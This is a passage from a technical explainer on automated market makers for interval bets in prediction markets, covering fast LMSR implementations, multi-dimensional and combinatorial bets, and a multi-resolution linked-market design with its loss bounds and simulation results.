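with one term per piece. A thousand trades create at most 2,001 pieces on any grid. If C₀ is $100, the starting range for C is at most $100 wide, and 20 halvings pin it down to within a hundredth of a cent. That takes about 40,000 logarithms, a trivial amount of work. The time grows in proportion to the number of endpoints, which is much worse than the LMSR tree's logarithm but has nothing to do with N. Replacing cell counts with widths gives the same calculation for a continuous range. Sampling may still be useful for bets on combinations of yes-or-no events,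 where the outcomes don't fall into a short list of pieces.

### Bets on several numbers at once

A trader may want to bet that Amazon shares will open between 190 and 200 and Google shares between 180 and 190 on the same day. On a chart with one price along each axis, this bet is a rectangle. Dudík and colleagues left open whether their designs extend to two or more dimensions. They thought an existing kind of multi-dimensional tree might give an efficient LMSR, but saw no clear way to generalise their balanced tree.

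Hossain and colleagues answered much of this question by showing that any fast method for running an LMSR gives a fast method for solving a problem in computational geometry, and vice versa. The problem is to keep weights on a set of points, report the total weight in any permitted region, and multiply all the weights in a region by a common factor.

For rectangles in d dimensions, with d at least 2, their method takes time proportional to n^(1 − 1/d), where n is the number of possible combinations of values. It is slower than in one dimension because the edges of a two-dimensional rectangle can cut through about √n blocks, while an interval's two ends cut through at most two blocks at each level of a tree. Two share indices on the one-cent grid have about 275 billion combinations, and the square root of that is 524,288, so a two-dimensional price takes roughly as much work as the slow cell-by-cell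 method takes in one dimension. A dramatically faster algorithm is unlikely, because Hossain and colleagues show that it could also multiply two m × m matrices in close to m² steps, and the best method they cite needs about m^2.37.

They do get logarithmic speed in several dimensions, with time proportional to (log n)^d, but for a different market maker, the quadratic scoring rule, in which a purchase adds to the weights instead of multiplying them. Their price formula is valid only while no cell's price is negative, and trading makes some prices negative almost immediately. With a million cells and b = 100, buying one share of half the range moves the formula's price for that half from 50 cents to $1,250.50.

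Their most general result uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a collection of securities, which is the size of the largest set of outcomes that the collection shatters. A collection shatters a set if, for every subset of it, some security pays on the outcomes in that subset and on no others in the set. The VC dimension of intervals is 2, because some interval contains both, either or neither of any two points, but no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one. If the VC dimension stays bounded as n grows, an LMSR can run in less than linear time. If it doesn't, no method that uses memory proportional to n can do so. This negative result applies to bets on each of K separate yes-or-no events, because their VC dimension grows without bound as K grows.

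Building the tree takes a lot of computation when the securities aren't familiar geometric shapes. *Low-Crossing Spanning Paths via Quasi-Uniform Sampling and their Applications* (Csikós and Mustafa, 2026) reduced the time for m securities from n^(2 + 2/d) + m n^(2/d) steps to about mn + n², ignoring logarithmic factors, where d measures how finely the securities can divide up the outcomes. The construction pairs up outcomes so that no security separates many of the pairs. A security separates a pair if it pays on one outcome and not the other. Earlier algorithms either searched for the best pair each time or kept a weight for every possible pair. Csikós and Mustafa keep weights only on the securities, draw some at random, and pair two outcomes that those securities don't separate.

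The time per trade stays the same. There is no improvement for rectangles, because their trees already take only about n log n steps to build. Csikós and Mustafa give the example of betting on which candidates will fill the top few places in a contest. With ten candidates there are 120 possible top threes and 3,628,800 finishing orders, so n² is about 13 trillion. But only one top three can happen, so a program could run this market by keeping 120 totals.

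## The second 2021 design: linked markets at several levels of detail

The balanced tree makes an LMSR fast, but the operator's worst-case loss still grows with every extra bit of precision. Dudík and colleagues' second design runs several LMSRs side by side, from coarse to fine, and lets the operator put less money behind the fine ones.

Level k divides the range from 0 to 1 into 2^k equal intervals, so level 1 has two halves and level 2 has four quarters. Each level is an LMSR with its own liquidity parameter, b_k. The same interval can be bought at more than one level. For example, [0, 0.5) is one cell at level 1 and two cells at level 2. If the market maker priced the levels separately, a trader could buy the interval at one level and sell it at the other for a profit. To prevent this, the market maker trades between the levels after every purchase until all their prices match.

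Pennock had already used this method for elections. Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock (2012), in *A Tractable Combinatorial Market Maker Using Constraint Generation*, start from a pricing problem on the betting exchange Intrade. The price of "Romney to sweep the first five primaries", which included Iowa, could exceed that of "Romney to win Iowa". Their program ran many small LMSRs on such events and looked for logically impossible price combinations. It could find only some of them, because finding every arbitrage among arbitrary combinations of events is computationally intractable. Nested intervals have a much simpler structure, and the 2021 design removes all arbitrage.

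### One purchase in a two-level market

Suppose there are only two levels, b = 1 at both, and nobody has traded. Ann buys log 2 (about 0.693) shares of [0, 0.25) at the fine level. This doubles the weight of that quarter, so the four weights are now 2, 1, 1 and 1. The fine level's price for [0, 0.5) rises to 3/5, or 60 cents, while the coarse level's price for the same interval is still 50 cents.

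The market maker now buys t shares of [0, 0.5) at the coarse level and sells t shares of each of its two quarters at the fine level. This bundle pays nothing overall, whatever the outcome, because any payout at one level cancels the payout at the other. It does move the prices. The odds on [0, 0.5) become e^t to 1 at the coarse level and 3e^(−t) to 2 at the fine level, and they are equal when

t = ½ log 1.5 ≈ 0.203.

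| Price in cents | Opening | After Ann's purchase | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.5), coarse level | 50 | 50 | 55.1 |
| [0, 0.5), fine level | 50 | 60 | 55.1 |
| [0, 0.25) | 25 | 40 | 36.7 |
| [0.25, 0.5) | 25 | 20 | 18.4 |
| [0.5, 0.75) | 25 | 20 | 22.5 |
| [0.75, 1) | 25 | 20 | 22.5 |

The market maker earns about one cent by buying low and selling high, and it passes this on to Ann, who pays 21.3 cents instead of 22.3. In the 2012 election market, the operator kept these savings. Under that rule, Ann could still save nearly the whole cent by splitting her order into many tiny ones, because the program would correct the prices after each. Passing the saving on removes her reason to do this.

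In the last column, the quarter next to Ann's falls to 18.4 cents, while the two distant quarters fall only to 22.5 cents each, because the coarse level holds the total for the lower half close to 50 cents. An ordinary LMSR would lower all three prices by the same amount. With a number like inflation, someone who thinks 0.2 is likely will usually think 0.3 more likely than 0.8, so the adjacent quarter should fall less than the distant ones. Ann can correct this by also buying the wider interval, but the market maker doesn't correct it automatically.

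### Correcting every level along one path

With more levels, a purchase at level ℓ makes prices at that level inconsistent with prices at every finer level. Let B_ℓ be the sum of b_k over all levels k finer than ℓ. The correcting bundle combines buying B_ℓ shares of the interval at level ℓ with selling, at each finer level k, b_k shares of every cell inside that interval. If the outcome lands in the interval, the payoffs from the bought and sold shares again cancel.

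Weighting the sales by b_k is what makes the method fast. Selling t × b_k shares in an LMSR with liquidity b_k multiplies the weights of those cells by e^(−t), and this factor is the same at every finer level. Finer levels that had matching prices before the correction therefore still have matching prices afterwards, and the program can treat them as one. It needs a single number,

t = b_ℓ / (b_ℓ + B_ℓ) × log( odds at the finer levels / odds at level ℓ ),

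where a negative t means trading the bundle in the opposite direction. Put another way, the logarithm of the corrected odds is an average of the two old values, weighted by liquidity. In Ann's market the weights were equal, so the correction landed halfway between log 1 and log 1.5.

Once the levels match on an interval, they also match everywhere outside it, because a trade inside the interval changes all the outside prices at that level by a common factor. The only remaining mismatch is with coarser levels, over the wider interval that contains this one. The program corrects that interval next, then the one containing it, and so on up to the whole range. At the end, every price at every level is a sum of prices at the finest level. The finest-level prices come from an ordinary LMSR and form a probability distribution, so no arbitrage remains.

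As in the first design, the program handles an interval's two endpoints separately. However many trades have already been made, the number of steps for each endpoint is its precision, the number of halvings needed to reach it. The endpoint 0.5 takes one halving and 0.375 takes three. On the one-cent S&P 500 grid, the paper's example bet has a lower endpoint of 2957.60, which takes 15 halvings, and an upper endpoint of 3804.59, which takes all 19.

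The program stores only the part of the tree that trades have reached. Each stored node records the shares traders have bought and the bundles the market maker has bought. To find a price, the program works down from the top of the tree, dividing each interval's price between its two halves. Where no trade has reached, it divides the price in proportion to width. Quoting the cost of an order is more awkward than in an LMSR, where the cost follows from the current price. The program has to carry out the purchase, note the cost and then undo everything.

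### A loss limit for any precision

The LMSR at level k has 2^k cells, so it can lose at most b_k log(2^k), or k b_k log 2. The market maker's own trades between levels don't add to this. Their payouts cancel, and each LMSR's limit holds for any sequence of trades, whoever makes them. The worst-case loss of the whole market is therefore at most

log 2 × ( b₁ + 2b₂ + 3b₃ + … ).

If this sum is finite, the operator's possible loss stays bounded however many levels it adds. Dudík and colleagues suggest reducing liquidity geometrically. With b_k = b/2^k, the sum is 2b and the loss limit is about 1.39b, whatever the precision. A single LMSR on the 19-bit S&P 500 grid can lose about 13.2b. With b = 100, the limits are $139 and $1,317. The comparison is fair because the liquidities at all the levels add up to b and a bet on half the range costs the same in both markets.

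The paper's example rate, 1/k^2.01, shrinks only just fast enough to keep the loss limit finite. The sum of k/k^2.01 is about 100.6, which puts the limit at about 70 times the scale b. With b = 100, an operator could lose up to about $7,000, which is more than with the plain LMSR at one-cent precision. But nearly all of that loss would come from impractically fine levels, and a market with this rate that stops at level 19 can lose only about 2.4b.

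### What the operator gives up

Because the prices match, the whole market behaves like a chain of two-way LMSRs, each dividing one interval into halves. The paper doesn't give this description, but it follows from the cost function. The liquidity for dividing an interval at level ℓ is B_ℓ. If b_k = b/2^k and there is no final level, the first halving has liquidity b, the second b/2, and the third b/4.

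These amounts also set the reward for information. With b = 100, a trader who knows the correct half of an untouched market can make up to $69, and one who also knows the correct quarter can make another $35. The tenth halving is worth 14 cents and the nineteenth about 0.03 cents, which is too little for anyone to research the last cent of a share index. In an LMSR, each halving is worth $69. At the slower rate of 1/k^2.01, the nineteenth halving is still worth about $3.60, so an operator who cares about fine detail may reasonably accept the weaker guarantee.

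The operator can still choose how to divide the subsidy. In the constant log utility market maker that Papireddygari and colleagues studied, a trader who knows only which half is correct can take nearly the entire loss budget, compared with at most half of it under the geometric rate.

Thin liquidity at the fine levels also makes narrow intervals expensive to buy in quantity. For 100 shares of one cell on the one-cent grid, an LMSR with b = 100 charges about 0.03 cents, while the multi-resolution market with b_k = 100/2^k charges about $24. It still charges about $24 if Ann picks a cell a billion times narrower. The opening price of such a cell is tiny, but her first fraction of a share pushes it up steeply. An order for 1,000 shares costs about $861, almost exactly the payout minus the operator's maximum loss.

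The multi-resolution market pays $1 per winning share, limits the operator's loss and keeps its prices responsive. It lacks interval cost continuity, since the cost of a fixed number of shares doesn't fall to zero as the interval narrows. Lacking this property seems to be how the design avoids contradicting Gao and Chen's 2010 impossibility theorem, though this link is an inference because the 2021 paper doesn't cite the theorem.

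Prices for large orders also depend on where an interval lies relative to the halving points. The intervals [0, 0.5) and [0.25, 0.75) both open at 50 cents. In the same market, 100 shares cost $62 for the first and $72 for the second, because the second interval spans parts of both halves and relies on the less liquid quarters. An LMSR would charge $62 for either. This is a drawback because many forecasts centre on the middle of the range. The operator can move the midpoint by mapping outcomes onto the 0-to-1 scale differently, but cannot remove it.

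### Ten simulated traders

Dudík and colleagues tested the design in a simulation with ten traders and an underlying signal of 0.4. Each trader's belief was a beta distribution, a probability distribution over values from 0 to 1, based on noisy observations of the signal. The number of observations ranged from 16 for the worst-informed trader to 160 for the best-informed. All ten were risk-averse in the same way. The outcome had 10 bits of precision, or 1,024 possible values.

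At each step the program picked a trader at random and drew 50 candidate intervals, with endpoints sampled from her belief and rounded to the market's precision. She worked out the best number of shares for each interval and made the single best trade. This continued until nobody wanted to trade. The program generated 40 such sequences and replayed them with three market makers on equal budgets: an LMSR with 4 bits (16 cells), an LMSR with 8 bits (256 cells), and a multi-resolution market that split its budget evenly between those two levels. Since all three faced the same arrivals and candidate draws, any difference in the results came from the market maker.

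On the 16 coarse cells, the 4-bit LMSR approached its final accuracy faster than the 8-bit LMSR, but it could not collect finer information. The split market was almost as fast as the 4-bit LMSR on the coarse cells and did about as well as the 8-bit LMSR on the fine ones. Differences in liquidity partly explain these results. For the same budget, the 4-bit LMSR can have twice the liquidity of the 8-bit one. By the chain description above, the split market has 1.5 times the 8-bit LMSR's liquidity for the first four halvings and half of it for the next four. The lower liquidity on fine bets apparently did little harm here.

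For a given number of trades, each market had a best budget, so more liquidity isn't always better. If the budget is below about 8, in units where a winning share pays 1, and the operator wants information quickly, the authors recommend restricting traders to coarse intervals. With more money, the operator can support fine intervals or leave part of the budget unspent.

Dudík, Rogers and colleagues (2017) explain this in *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets* by splitting the error of a market's forecast into three parts. Sampling error arises because traders have imperfect information. Market-maker bias is the gap between the prices traders would reach among themselves and the prices at which they stop trading with the market maker. For small b, it grows roughly in proportion to b. Convergence error is the error that remains because trading hasn't settled yet, and it shrinks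 faster when b is larger. A larger budget therefore lets prices settle sooner, but further from the traders' consensus.

The 2021 simulation measured error against that consensus, the price at which the ten traders would clear the market among themselves. This captures bias and convergence error but leaves out sampling error, so a market could score perfectly and still forecast badly if its traders were wrong.

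The test was also easy. The beliefs all came from one smooth family and would nearly always have had a single peak, whereas a main reason for selling intervals is to reveal distributions with odd shapes. The multi-resolution market had liquidity at only two levels, so the simulation didn't cover any of the schedules that give a constant loss at unlimited precision. The paper reports no running times, and its speed results are proofs about the number of steps.

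Some evidence for the general method of linking markets comes from human forecasts. In a survey before the 2008 US presidential election, 16,000 people gave more than 300,000 probability estimates. The 2012 election paper turned each estimate into a simulated trader. On a subset covering ten states, Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock found that automatic arbitrage removal gave clearly better forecasts than independent markets, except when traders had budgets close to $1. However, those bets were on combinations of states, and the people who gave the estimates never traded.

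### Choosing between the two designs

Dudík and colleagues prefer the balanced LMSR tree for its speed and lower storage needs, especially when the operator expects bets to concentrate on a few intervals. If traders used only ten endpoints, no path in that tree would be longer than four steps. The multi-resolution tree can't rebalance itself, so reaching an endpoint such as 3804.59 takes 19 steps even if traders use no other, and the program has to store the nodes along that path.

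The LMSR, however, requires the operator to fix the liquidity and limit the precision of bets before trading starts, which often means guessing how much interest there will be. The authors recommend the multi-resolution market to an operator who can't make that guess, or who values some levels of detail more than others. In their example, an operator who expects most of the information at 4 bits but wants to allow bets at up to 8 can put liquidity at those two levels only, and set each amount by how much she would pay for that information.
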